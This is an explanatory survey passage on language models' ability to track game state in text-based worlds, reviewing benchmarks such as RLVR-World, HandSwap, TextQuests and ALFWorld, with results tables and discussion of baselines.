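Wang and colleagues calculated that GPT-4's accuracy would fall below 1% after ten steps (0.599^10 is about 0.6%). The calculation assumes that every command changes something and that errors are independent. They didn't run a ten-step test, but *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy does fall below 1%.

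### Why the changed cases matter

In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the same task. They first trained it to imitate answers from the larger DeepSeek-R1, then used reinforcement learning on groups of answers, as Hwang and colleagues had done with chess puzzles. This made each answer more or less probable according to (R − mean)/(standard deviation), where R is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group.

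The simplest reward gave an answer 1 if everything in it was right and 0 otherwise. The untrained model was right in fewer than one in a thousand cases where the game state changed, so without the imitation stage, almost all its answers in those cases would have received the same score of 0.

| Model | Unchanged | Changed | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.0% | 0.1% | 7.1% |
| After imitation | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
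| After reinforcement learning, simple reward | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| After reinforcement learning, task-specific reward | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4, differences only | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |
| Always repeating the current state | 100% | 0% | 59% |

The last row is a baseline that always predicts no change. Its score is calculated from the other rows, whose averages imply that the state changes in about 41% of the test cases. This baseline beats the model trained with the simple reward and comes within six points of GPT-4 without simulating anything, so the overall score is almost useless as a measure of simulation.

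The baseline scores zero on the changed cases, so a model can only succeed on them by working out what the command does. The best trained model got 34% of these right, compared with 84% of the unchanged ones. Reinforcement learning with the task-specific reward added 45 percentage points on unchanged cases but only 10 on changed ones, so it mostly taught the model when to leave the state unchanged. This is useful when a player tries to open a locked door, for example, but it is a small part of simulating a game.

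Wu and colleagues say their model rivals GPT-4 overall but falls short on changed cases, which they attribute to its limited capacity. The gap is larger than the one in their table, because GPT-4 scored 59.9% on changed cases when it wrote out the full state. The test cases also come from the same 31 games as the rest of the dataset, so the results don't show how well the trained model would simulate a new game.

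### Wrong answers with the right state in the prompt

GPT-4 got more than a third of the unchanged cases wrong when it had to write out the full state. The correct state was already in its prompt, so forgetting can't explain these errors. GPT-4 may have predicted a change that didn't happen, or altered a property by mistake while copying a long list. Copying mistakes probably account for many of the errors, because accuracy on unchanged cases rose when GPT-4 only had to write the differences. Invalid formatting is a less likely cause, since Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 usually got the format right.

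A wrong written state is therefore weak evidence about what a model represents internally, as it was when GPT-4o wrote out chess boards. The probes on T5 avoided this problem by reading TextWorld facts from the activations. Researchers could combine the two methods on an open model by training a probe to detect whether the cup is full, reading it just before the model writes the cup's entry, and counting how often the probe is right when the written answer is wrong. If this happened often, the model would be losing the information as it wrote.

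### Swapping objects and pressing switches

Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested whether models can keep track of a series of changes rather than a single transition. They used three small worlds and up to ten updates. In LinearWorld, three people standing in a line swap places, and the question is whether one is to the left or right of another. In HandSwap, one person holds an apple, another holds a banana and a third holds nothing, and they exchange what they hold. In Lights, five switches control the lights in three rooms.

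Rezaee and colleagues ran 50 sequences per task and asked a question after each number of updates. The models saw one solved example before each question. The table shows accuracy on HandSwap, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | No swaps | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 5 swaps | 10 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 62% | 45% | 31% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 58% | 32% | 24% |
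| Llama 3 70B, told to reason in writing | 100% | 100% | 72% | 82% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Always the initial state | 100% | 35% | 40% | 40% | 34% |

All these models could interpret the question, since they always answered correctly when nobody swapped anything. Without written reasoning, Llama 3 70B was no better than guessing after five swaps. Written reasoning helped it a great deal but helped GPT-3.5 much less. GPT-3.5 scored 35% after five swaps when it used written reasoning.

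GPT-4o often reasoned in writing without being told to, so its near-perfect scores don't show that it tracks the swaps in its activations. The correlation between the length of its answers and the number of updates was 0.85 without an instruction to reason and 0.91 with one. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 0.35 and 0.79. A test of internal tracking in GPT-4o would have had to restrict it to a one-word answer.

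Lights was easier for Llama 3 70B, which was right 88% of the time after five presses without being told to reason. This is probably because each switch always turns particular lights on or always turns them off. The answer then depends only on the last press that affects the room, which the model can find by query-time retrieval. In HandSwap, finding the last swap that involves a person isn't enough, because the answer also depends on what the other person was holding just before that swap.

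A variant of LinearWorld supports this explanation. Instead of swapping places, people moved by a given number of steps, as in "Entity A moves 5 units to the left". Models did better on this version, although it requires arithmetic. Their written answers showed that they often added up all of one person's moves and ignored the order of events, a shortcut that doesn't work for swaps.

The paper appeared in 2025 but tested models from 2024 or earlier, so its scores are weak evidence about current systems. The contrast between swaps and switches is more useful, because it suggests the number of updates matters less than whether each update depends on the result of the one before.

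### Hundreds of turns in *Zork*

Published text adventures are far longer. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) had models play 25 games by Infocom, the company behind *Zork*, for up to 500 turns each. The models received the full game history at every turn but had no notepad or mapping tool. A model's score is the average share of each game's necessary milestones that it reached. In half of the runs, the prompt also contained Infocom's official hint booklets.

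| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% |

These scores don't measure state tracking directly. The hints help with puzzles but don't cover where the player has left things, so GPT-5's gain of 32 points suggests that much of its difficulty without them came from the puzzles. Entropic Thoughts' *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures* gives another reason for caution. GPT-4o earned more achievements than the chat version of GPT-5, a newer model, in two of the four games it tested.

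The individual mistakes that Phan and colleagues describe are more informative. In *Zork I*, models wrote that they had dropped a matchbook in the Studio when they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room. In *Wishbringer*, most models had trouble getting back down a cliff, although they only needed to reverse the directions they had taken on the way up. In both cases the prompt contained the information, so the models failed to retrieve or use it. Such errors became more common as the history grew, sometimes to more than 100,000 tokens.

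Current models probably do better, though evidence from text adventures is thin. *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, a 2026 blog post, describes a homemade game with ten rooms, three keys and a room that the player rotates with a crank in another room. An agent built on Claude Opus 5 was the first to solve it. The rotating room makes the game a good test because the player can't rely on a fixed map. But this is only one game, and the software around the model may have contributed to the result.

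### Keeping the state outside the model

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra developed its own shorthand for tracking state and planning. ARC-AGI-3 consists of abstract turn-based games, not text adventures, and the player has to discover the goals of each game. The model scored 99.9% with software that kept its earlier reasoning available between requests and compressed long conversations, so access to its own notes may have helped.

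*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* tests the use of such notes more directly, by moving the tracking into an ordinary computer program. After each turn, the program calculates sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁), where s is the stored state, o is the latest observation and a is the previous action. The agent, based on GPT-5.6 Luna, receives this state and the task instructions but not the earlier history. The same model proposed and revised versions of φ, and the researchers kept those that preserved the agent's success with less text.

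They tested the agent on household tasks in ALFWorld and science tasks in ScienceWorld, two text-based environments. Over three runs of 254 tasks, it succeeded 81.9% of the time with the programs and 80.2% with the full history, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With only the most recent turns, cut to about the same length as the stored state, it succeeded 71.9% of the time. The agent therefore needed some older information, and it could evidently find enough of it in the full history.

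To find out which facts mattered, the researchers hid one group of them at a time from the agent while the program kept updating the complete state.

| Hidden facts | Change in success, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Progress through the task | −36.1 |
| Recent observations | −29.3 |
| Places already explored | −29.1 |
| Objects and containers | −15.5 |
| Last action and its result | −10.0 |
| Inventory | −8.5 |
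| Current location | −5.2 |
| Goal | +0.5 |

Hiding the goal made no measurable difference because the instructions already contained it. The other rows are only roughly comparable, since each covers just the task types whose programs stored that kind of fact, which ranged from four to eight of the ten.

The largest effect on a single type of task came from hiding the program's record of which objects were already clean. When the agent had to clean an object and put it somewhere, hiding this record cut success from 73% to 4%, because the agent found the object and then kept cleaning it until it ran out of turns. The agent had never mentioned the record in its written reasoning, so a model's written reasoning can leave out part of the state that its actions depend on.
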